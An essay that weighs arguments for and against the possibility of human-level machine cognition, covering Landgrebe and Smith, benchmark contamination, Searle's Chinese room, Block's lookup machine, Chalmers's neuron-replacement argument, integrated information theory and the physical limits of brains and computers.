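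Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model, but say that leaders in the field, such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out the revolution that modelling complex systems would require. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that this revolution would have to be more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, and that the opinion of two great physicists doesn't show what later mathematicians can't do.

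Landgrebe and Smith also argue that thermodynamics limits what people can model. But brains deal with new situations while obeying the laws of thermodynamics, so a machine would not have to break those laws to do the same.

At most, then, the argument shows that human-level machines are impossible in practice. Landgrebe and Smith came close to agreeing in 2026, when they wrote that people could be simulable in principle even if, as they claim, nobody can obtain the models in practice. If they are right, human-level machines cannot be built in practice but remain possible in principle. To establish practical impossibility, they would have to show that no future mathematics could succeed, and neither could any method that does without a complete model.

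### How good must a model be?

Rapaport also objects that a machine doesn't need a perfect model. People crash cars, miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, and a machine that did the same could still be human-level. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demanded perfection. They say that nobody knows how to emulate, "at any level of exactness", even a parrot that masters a new situation while foraging.

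This is hard to reconcile with their other work. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that machines can partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Forecasts are useful even though they are partial. If machines can do this, the question is how complete an emulation of the mind must be to match an average person, and Landgrebe and Smith do not give a way to measure this.

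They do argue that machines can't learn to converse, because after a few exchanges a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy, and nobody can collect enough training material to cover them all. The arithmetic is right, since four turns with 1,000 sensible options each can go in 10^12 ways. But children face the same number of possibilities and still learn to converse, so learning can't require examples of every possible conversation.

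Landgrebe and Smith also cite turbulence as a reason people can't be modelled. When Rapaport asked what it has to do with cognition, they replied that the brain's blood vessels are full of it and that electric currents spread through the brain in a similar way. But blood flows smoothly through most healthy vessels. Even where the flow is turbulent, an emulation would have to include the eddies only if they changed what neurons do in ways that matter to behaviour, rather than just slightly altering how oxygen is delivered.

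### Building without a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith also assume that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of general AI also covers a machine that handles the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do, even if it doesn't resemble a brain.

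They reply that engineers can build something to meet a set of requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But in the same 2024 article they say that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car's tyres, and that the tests a machine must pass need not be mathematical. They also quote Landgrebe's remark that designing deep neural networks is "like alchemy", because engineers try different data and designs until something works. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which he considers one of the great achievements of human culture. He adds that it does worse on proteins unlike any whose structure is known. AlphaFold still shows that engineers can build a very capable system without first having a complete theory of what it models.

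The strongest evidence against their argument is their own claim, in the 2026 essay, that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, although nobody can model these processes mathematically. If that is true, at least one physical system copes with complex surroundings without an adequate model of them, so the lack of such a model can't be what stops a machine from coping.

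Simon presses this point by asking how well people cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both sun cream and an umbrella. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the weather, people don't cope. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that a computer can't do it, since computers can follow rules of thumb. They agree that the argument Simon attacks has this flaw, but deny that they made that argument.

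Landgrebe and Smith could still hold that brains cope because they are complex systems, and that machines never can because they are logic systems. Simon doubts that machines must lack the seven properties of complex systems. For example, a neural network's settings change throughout training and can get stuck at different values depending on where they start. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a logic system can produce output like a complex system's without being complex itself. That doesn't help them if machines are judged by their behaviour, because then only output counts. They also say that a nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control, when it becomes a complex system. So engineers can build things that become complex systems, although they seldom want to.

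Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the idea of evolving intelligent machines partly because nobody can model how evolution works. But evolution produced the brain without anyone modelling it.

### What test scores can prove

A working machine would settle the question without any theory, and some people take rising scores on standard tests as a sign that one is near. Landgrebe and Smith reject this evidence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects on which leading models scored close to 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on this test. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that their training data contained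 test answers.

Contamination makes a model look better than it is, while some of the flawed tests made models look worse by rejecting correct programs. SWE-bench Pro is a later test designed to limit contamination, and leading models scored only about 23 per cent on it when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

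Landgrebe and Smith give similar examples from other tests. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid wrong answers from multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess the hidden answers, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

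Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests do not prove their thesis. A test that overstates an ability doesn't show that machines lack it, and models still have some success, though less, on tests that resist contamination. But they predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every long question is a new sequence and chatbots answer many of them sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith must mean questions that are new in kind, and they would have to say in advance how to recognise one.

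### Uses that no list contains

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a related argument, that organisms notice opportunities nobody has defined for them. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or hold a window ajar. Its other uses depend on what is nearby and what somebody wants, so nobody could list them all in advance. They concluded that algorithms cannot find new uses as organisms do, and therefore cannot produce general AI.

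In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues extend the argument from uses to relevance. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem and the possible moves, while an organism lives in a "large world", where it must first pick out what matters. What matters varies from one organism to another. To a single-celled paramecium, water is as thick as syrup and has to be drilled through, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body. A program could follow rules for choosing what is relevant, but it would need further rules to tell it when those apply, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms escape this regress because they have their own goals, which ultimately come from the need to stay alive.

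The premise that nobody can list every use is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can produce things that are on no list, just as a few rules of grammar generate sentences that nobody has written down. A program that represented a screwdriver's length and stiffness, and could simulate pushing it under a window frame, might find that the screwdriver can hold the window open, even though its programmer never thought of that. It wouldn't find every possible use, but neither do people, and a human-level machine only has to find about as many as they do.

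The regress is no more an obstacle for machines than for organisms. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its chemistry makes it, and it needs no rule about which rules apply. A program's built-in responses can end the regress in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the program's goals come from its makers and so are not its own. That may affect whether the machine is a real agent, but it doesn't show that the machine would perform worse.

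They also grant that an algorithm might superficially mimic how organisms judge relevance. They mainly argue against computationalism, which the positive argument doesn't depend on. To rule out human-level machines, they would have to identify a task that average people can do but no such imitation could.

In the Brain Inspired podcast's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still treated judging relevance as a basic difference between organisms and AI. Even if he is right, people might build a machine that maintains itself as organisms do. Against Professional Philosophy's *Organic Systems, Mechanical Systems, the Dependency of the Mechanical on the Organic* (2024) quotes Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin, who in 2021 foresaw a future without sharp boundaries between evolved and designed systems. The essay accepts most of their reasoning but argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from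 it. If Bongard and Levin are right, the biological argument would limit algorithms but not everything people can build.

### Know-how without rules

Beginning in the 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on know-how that nobody can write down. The rule "Keep a safe distance from the car in front" helps only drivers who can already tell what distance is safe in heavy rain or behind a nervous learner. More rules could cover those cases, but applying each one would also take judgement. Dreyfus concluded that the programmers of his day would fail in their attempt to write out common sense as facts and rules.

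He was largely right about that method, but learning systems have since shown that a computer can acquire know-how that nobody has written down. The ImageNet network of 2012 learned to recognise teapots without anyone giving it a rule for doing so. The millions of numbers it learned, together with the instructions for using them, are an algorithm that nobody could have written. So the fact that people can't state a skill as rules is no evidence that a machine can't acquire it.

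Dreyfus also doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they had human needs and a human-like body. He told a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It did very well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Learning systems still make this kind of mistake, which is a simple case of distribution shift.

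Landgrebe and Smith now make a similar point about practical intelligence, the unconscious skill behind most human behaviour. They say that machines can never acquire it because nobody could supply the training data. But a robot can produce its own data by trying things and recording what happens, much as a child does when learning to ride a bicycle. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot had climbed a Swiss mountain path in about the time recommended for human hikers. It had learned to walk by trial and error in a simulation, where its builders randomly varied the ground to prepare it for unfamiliar terrain. Walking is a narrow skill, but it is a physical one that the robot learned without written rules and used in conditions that differed from its training.

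## Would a machine that matched human behaviour really think?

If behaviour is the only standard, it is hard to deny the last premise of the positive argument, that whatever matches the brain's processing has human-level cognition. But many philosophers think a machine could give all the right answers without understanding any of them, or without having any experience.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a user entered a story about a man who ordered a hamburger, found it burnt and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't mention this.

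Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules as a program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

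He later reduced the argument to three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They work on symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have meanings. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form is not enough for meaning.

Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The first premise follows from what a program is, and few people deny the second. The story of the room is supposed to establish the third.

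Searle's conclusion applies only to programs. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also thought that an artificial machine could think if it had the brain's power to produce understanding, perhaps with a different chemistry. Some critics told him that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever physical processes understanding requires. He did not object to this, but pointed out that it was no longer a claim about programs.

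### Three replies

Searle's critics most often answered that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. But he could correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate the hamburger, yet have no idea of the answer when asked in English. Memorising the rules has given him an ability that he can't use in his own thinking, so his ignorance doesn't settle whether the memorised process understands anything. Searle answered that the man's English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle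 follows which. But the point in dispute is whether the Chinese part knows more than that.

Searle complained, fairly, that supporters of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands. But the burden of proof is his, because he claims that no program is enough, so if the case is undecided, his third premise is unproven. The story also makes the program sound far simpler than it would have to be. If Carlsmith is right that matching a brain probably takes no more than 10^15 operations a second, a man performing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to produce one second of thought, and intuitions about what such a process would understand are weak evidence.

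The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Here too, he infers that the whole robot doesn't understand because the man inside it doesn't.

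The brain-simulator reply is the most relevant to emulation. It supposes that the program simulates every firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse, until the answer comes out. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. But a brain understands Chinese even though none of its neurons does. Searle explained this difference by saying that brains have causal powers that a simulation of their firing pattern leaves out. He compared these powers with photosynthesis, but did not identify the chemistry responsible.

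### Storms and sums

Searle also argued that critics confuse simulating a thing with duplicating it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he saw no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand anything.

In a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* on the forum LessWrong, one participant replied that a simulated calculator really does add and an emulated Atari console lets people play its games. If the original is a computation, simulating it performs the same computation.

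Searle had anticipated examples like the calculator. He wrote that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four, and that only its users give the symbols a meaning. So even though a simulated sum clearly gets the right result, people can still disagree about whether the simulation understands that result.

Much of thinking is like arithmetic, where an answer is equally correct whether it is written in ink or stored as electrical charges. Simulating this kind of thinking produces real results, whereas simulating a storm produces no real water. If a program simulates someone planning a route, a driver can follow the route, and if it simulates a chemist designing a drug, a factory can make the drug.

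Pain is harder to classify than calculation because it isn't an answer to a problem. If a pattern of brain activity is enough to produce pain, an accurate enough simulation would share that pattern and be in pain. If pain depends on some physical property of living tissue, the simulation would no more be in pain than a simulated storm would be wet. Comparing pain to calculation or to a storm can't show which view is true, because each comparison assumes one of them.

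### A machine with a stored reply to everything

Searle said little about how the rules in his room might work. The crudest method would be to list every possible conversation in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) used such a machine to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, programmers store all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on.

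Block imagined a machine whose programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance. It would pass any test that lasted an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to a man who is no good at chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block extended the example to a robot with every human ability, which could in principle work the same way because the senses can distinguish only finitely many patterns in a given time.

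Block roughly estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, so the table would have to cover 10^1500 conversations. Storing only one reply to each possible remark would reduce this to about 10^750. Even if every atom in the observable universe stored one of these conversations, the machine would run out of replies after the interrogator's fifth remark.

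Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. That is a good answer. If the machine is as stupid as it seems, behaviour alone doesn't make something intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes this and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

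Behaviour is still very good evidence of thinking, whoever is right about the definition. A machine small enough to exist can't have stored most of its replies, so it has to work them out. If it talks sensibly for an hour about subjects its interrogator has chosen, it must be doing something much more like thinking than looking up answers. A short test or a familiar set of questions gives weaker evidence, because stored answers may be enough to pass it.

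Block also thought that a computer simulating every particle in a philosopher's body would not be doing philosophy, even if it made a robot behave exactly as she would. He offered this as an opinion. His lookup table example does little to support it, because no programmer wrote the simulation's replies in advance, so nobody else's intelligence explains them.

### Replacing a brain with chips

Chalmers (1995) argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious if its parts interacted as the brain's neurons do. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

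Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons with chips, one by one. Each chip receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. When every neuron has been replaced, he still behaves exactly as he always did. If the resulting robot has no experience, the man's experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way.

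If consciousness vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again could turn a whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers knew of no fundamental law of nature with a jump of that kind. If consciousness faded, someone halfway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, would have only faded experiences. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms but experiences a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. He reasons perfectly well but is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers found both outcomes so implausible that he concluded the robot would be conscious, though he didn't regard this as a proof.

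Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* relies partly on the idea that consciousness is vague. If someone takes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single removal stops it being a heap, but at some stage it is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. If consciousness has vague boundaries too, some of the people in Chalmers's series may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. It is then less obvious that the series must include someone like Joe, who is definitely conscious but almost completely mistaken about his own conscious experience.

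Another objection is that Chalmers assumes a chip can do a neuron's job. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation consciousness requires. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, the introduction to a conversation with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, gives an example of how this might happen. Some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too.

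This objection could also apply to performance. If no artificial part could do what a neuron does, the patient's behaviour would get worse as the surgeons replaced more neurons, which would cast doubt on the premise that machines can match the brain's processing. But metabolism is chemistry, which a model can include, and the replacement doesn't have to be a silicon chip. Cochlear implants already do part of the job of the sensory cells in the inner ear, although much more crudely. A machine that isn't a copy of a brain also doesn't need artificial neurons.

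### Is consciousness a property of living things?

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) is the most prominent recent version of Searle's view. Seth challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the technology's present course, but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay on Substack, calls this probably the most developed case for a biological view of consciousness.

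In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner questions whether life is the right place to draw the line. He accepts that the approach is indispensable to the study of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers could give a machine those properties without making it alive. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of.

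Integrated information theory gives a much more precise account of how a computer could simulate consciousness without producing it. The theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small circuits, each with three on–off units and therefore eight possible states. Each circuit advances by one state whenever it receives a 1, and signals when it has counted eight 1s. The three circuits behave identically, but their units are connected differently. The first has a high Φ and the second a lower one, while the third is, under the theory, two separate smaller systems with very little Φ.

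On this theory, an ordinary computer could simulate a brain and still have a very low Φ, because its own components don't affect one another as neurons do. The theory also gives a Φ of zero to any system in which signals travel only forwards from input to output. Since such a system can compute any function from inputs to outputs, it could in principle reproduce a conscious being's behaviour without being conscious.

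Functionalists, who believe that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of, can answer with a version of Chalmers's story. Suppose that a conventional computer gradually took over the work of a woman's neurons. As her Φ (integrated information theory's measure of consciousness) fell, she would still insist that her experience was as vivid as ever, and the theory's defenders have to accept that she would be wrong. Asking her wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same answer.

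### Does thinking need a body?

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that symbols get their meaning from an organism's interactions with the physical world, and Dreyfus doubted neural networks partly for this reason. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) separate two ideas that usually go together: embodiment, which is being physically present in the world, and grounding, which is a consistent link between symbols and something outside them. A program that trades shares online has no body in this sense, but its symbols for prices are grounded, since real trades determine the prices and its own orders can change them.

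Ma and Narayanan compare five established definitions of intelligence and conclude that anything with four features would satisfy all of them: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict text well from its statistics alone, but the other three features do need it. Something outside the symbols has to make one outcome better than another, and a system has to act and see the results before it can learn what causes what, though none of this has to happen in physical space.

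Their example is a language model that runs on a server, writes its own tools and must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and simple software, then concentrate on whichever earns more. A human helper would transfer the money and get past the checks that keep bots off websites, but would contribute no ideas.

They also think that interaction solves the Chinese room problem. Searle had already considered that suggestion, since the man inside his robot receives symbols from the world and acts on it. Interaction can improve what a machine does, but their argument, like the robot reply, leaves open whether interaction creates understanding.

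Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence doesn't require a body is weakest on physical intuition. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That may be true of intelligence in general, but human-level cognition does require it, because an average person can see that a stack of plates is about to fall or work out how to turn a sofa through a doorway. They also argue that a machine could learn such things from images and sound, as some programs have begun to do, but that this would be extremely inefficient. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in machines with bodies.

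If thinking requires a body, the simplest answer is to give the machine one. The robot that climbed a Swiss mountain path had a body. This requirement would limit which machines can think, but it is no reason to believe that none can.

### Performance without understanding

Searle assumes that the man in the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would. Block's machine also passes its test, and integrated information theory allows an unconscious system to behave just like a conscious one. Seth asks whether AI can be conscious as well as intelligent. Even if all these critics are right, a machine that understood and felt nothing could still outperform people at every task, from designing bridges to winning lawsuits. The understanding and feeling it lacked would still be very important, even though they gave people no advantage at any task.

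Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern what a system can do, the method it uses or its physical make-up. Only three concern what a system can do: the argument from Gödel's theorem, Landgrebe and Smith's argument from chaos, and the claim that consciousness would take too much computation. All three resemble objections to the premise that computers can match the brain's processing, and they are no stronger against digital consciousness.

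Most of the other 11 claims don't bear on how well a machine could perform. The claim that consciousness requires analogue processing would affect performance only if digital machines couldn't approximate what that processing does, and even then engineers could build analogue machines. The claims about grounding and bodies do bear on performance, because a system with no link to the world would make mistakes that a connected one could avoid. People can test those claims by giving machines practical tasks.

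Experience itself might be useful, as when pain teaches a child not to touch a hot stove. But a robot could record damage to its hand and avoid whatever caused it without feeling anything. Experience would give people a lasting advantage only if it affected their behaviour in some way that no unconscious process could imitate. In that case, an unconscious emulation would behave differently from the person it was based on, and researchers could look for the difference. Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a difference, because the man in his room answers as well as a native speaker without understanding a word.

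## Is there anything that would keep humans ahead for centuries?

The weaker claim, which several scientists have published in some form, is that nobody has given a principled reason why humans should stay smarter than machines over centuries. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" into something that computes better than a brain. A year later the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* that "no discernible principle" would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any living person.

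Koch's version is more cautious, because his word "discernible" allows for a barrier that nobody has noticed. Neither version implies that anyone will succeed in organising the particles. Listing every possible chess game is also allowed by the laws of physics, but it is infeasible in practice.

People would keep their lead only if some barrier stopped machines but not brains, people improved as fast as machines did, or something such as a ban stopped anyone from building better machines for centuries.

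### Speed, size and power

Physics limits both brains and machines, but brains run into its limits much sooner:

| | Human brain | Electronic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest signals | about 100 metres a second | about 10^8 metres a second |
| Fastest switching | up to about 1,000 spikes a second | several billion cycles a second |
| Size | about 1.4 kilograms | as large as a building |
| Power | about 20 watts | 100 million watts or more in a large data centre |

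*On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) gives the speed of signals in computers as about 100 million metres per second. At about 100 metres per second, a signal in the brain takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. In the same time, a computer signal could cross a machine 150 kilometres wide.

Evolution could not easily make brains much faster. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles the energy it uses but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster. Doubling the signals' speed would therefore take about four times the energy, and the brain already uses 20 per cent of the calories a resting person burns.

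Packing in more neurons by shrinking them doesn't work either. An axon fires when tiny pores in its membrane open, and heat sometimes opens a pore at random. One stray pore makes no difference in a thick axon, but it can set off a false signal in an axon less than about 150 to 200 billionths of a metre wide. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who helped calculate this, doubts that brains face a hard limit. He expects diminishing returns instead.

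Chips have similar problems. If a transistor is small enough, a single stray atom can change how it behaves. Moving data also uses about four fifths of a computer's power, roughly the same share that the human cortex uses for communication. But engineers can change the material or start again with a new design, whereas evolution has to modify a nervous system whose basic plan is some 600 million years old.

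Brains use energy more efficiently than machines. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts to perform about 10^15 operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate of what it takes to match a brain. The brain runs on 20 watts. This makes machines expensive, but it doesn't limit what they can do, because a machine can use as much power as its owners will pay for. A data centre that draws 100 million watts uses as much power as five million brains.

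The physical limits on computing speed are very far away. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to calculate that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules (mc²), so it could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nobody could build such a computer, which would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, but the gap between 10^15 and 10^50 leaves a lot of room for faster machines.

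### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour is slow even compared with the brain's own parts. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, although their senses take in about 10^9. For example, a fast typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

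People take in information slowly even when the speed of their fingers doesn't limit them. In one competition, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or about 12 a second. Other tasks in the survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects.

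A language model that writes 50 words a second produces about 250 bits a second by the measure used for typists, and a data centre can run thousands of copies at once. But speed doesn't give a machine an ability it lacks, because a faster computer running the wrong program still gets wrong answers. Zheng and Meister are therefore wrong to infer that machines will excel at every human task simply because their computing power keeps doubling. Speed matters once a machine has the ability. A machine that thought exactly as a person does, but a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

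Machines can also share what they learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. One computer can send that much to another over a fast home internet connection in about half a minute, while people have to teach every child from the beginning.

The estimate of 10 bits a second is controversial, and Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that it covers only what people do with their bodies. Thinking that isn't expressed in speech or movement might be faster. But it would keep people ahead only if it improved what they did, and their performance already includes any such improvement.

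### Improving people

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling, nutrition and health. The rise has since stopped or reversed in some of those countries, including Norway.

Genetic selection could go further. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom estimated the average IQ gain if a genetic test let parents choose the embryo with the highest expected IQ. They assumed that expected IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the tests then available would give a gain of about 2.5 points.

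Even the larger gain comes only once a generation, unless scientists learn to breed several generations of cells in the laboratory. Three centuries allow about twelve rounds of selection, and Shulman and Bostrom expected the gains to shrink. AI went from the image-labelling network of 2012 to the systems of 2026 in less than one human generation.

The other common proposal is to connect brains to computers. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks people communicate too slowly through their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. Present devices are slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, volunteers reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with a brain–computer interface and about 5 to 6 with a mouse. An implant that decodes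 intended speech has reached 62 words a minute, about half the speed of a fast typist.

These devices will improve, but Jiang argues that more electrodes will bring diminishing returns, because a person still has to form each intention and confirm that it is what she wants to say. He is also sceptical about loading skills directly into the brain. A pianist's pattern of brain activity suits her own hands, and it would be useful to another person only if it matched his muscles, senses and habits.

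It is also unclear whether an enhanced person would count as human. Chalmers measures human intelligence by present standards and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems. By that definition, if an implant made someone smarter than everyone else, machines would have overtaken people.

Calling her human wouldn't preserve the human lead for long. If her advantage came from the implant, engineers could use the same technology in a machine without a brain. She would stay ahead of that machine only if her brain added something no machine could supply, which would again require a barrier that stops machines but not brains. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for some years after computers beat the world champion. The programs then improved so much that the person had little to add.

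### A ban that lasts for centuries

People could also stay ahead by refusing to build better machines. Chalmers thinks a lack of will or active prevention is most likely to stop an explosion of machine intelligence, but he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then build such machines first.

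A ban on developing human-level AI would have to cover every country and survive every change of government, and it would become harder to enforce if computers kept getting cheaper. Nobody can rule out a lasting ban or a disaster that ends advanced technology, but neither would show that human-level machine cognition is impossible in principle.

### Can anything design what is smarter than itself?

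The AI researcher François Chollet offered a reason to think people could never build a machine smarter than themselves. In a 2017 essay quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than its own. He called this "a purely empirical statement" because billions of people have lived and none has done it.

Almost none of those people tried, and until the 1940s none of them had an electronic computer. Someone in 1902 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that nobody could build a powered aeroplane. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky questions Chollet's emphasis on individuals. Engineers design airliners in teams rather than alone.

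Chollet also made a broader claim, which Morning Coffee's blog post *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) quotes and disputes. He wrote that future superhuman AIs, which people will have developed together over centuries, will be no more able than we are to develop something greater than themselves. He was arguing against the idea that such AIs would improve themselves explosively, but his claim assumes that they will exist. Even if he is right, people would not keep their lead.

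In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann considered the similar question of whether a maker must be more complicated than its product. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, but living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated ones. He concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make equally or more complicated ones.

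He described how a machine above the threshold could work. Part A builds any machine from a coded description, part B copies descriptions, and part C controls the other two. Given a description of A, B and C, the machine builds a duplicate of itself, copies the description and puts the copy inside the duplicate. If someone adds a description of another device, D, the machine builds an offspring that includes D, even though the machine itself lacks it. A random change in the description could have the same effect, and the offspring would pass the change on.

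Von Neumann showed that no law of logic requires a product to be simpler than its maker, which removes one possible barrier. But a more complicated machine isn't necessarily smarter, and a person or machine still has to find the right description to build from.

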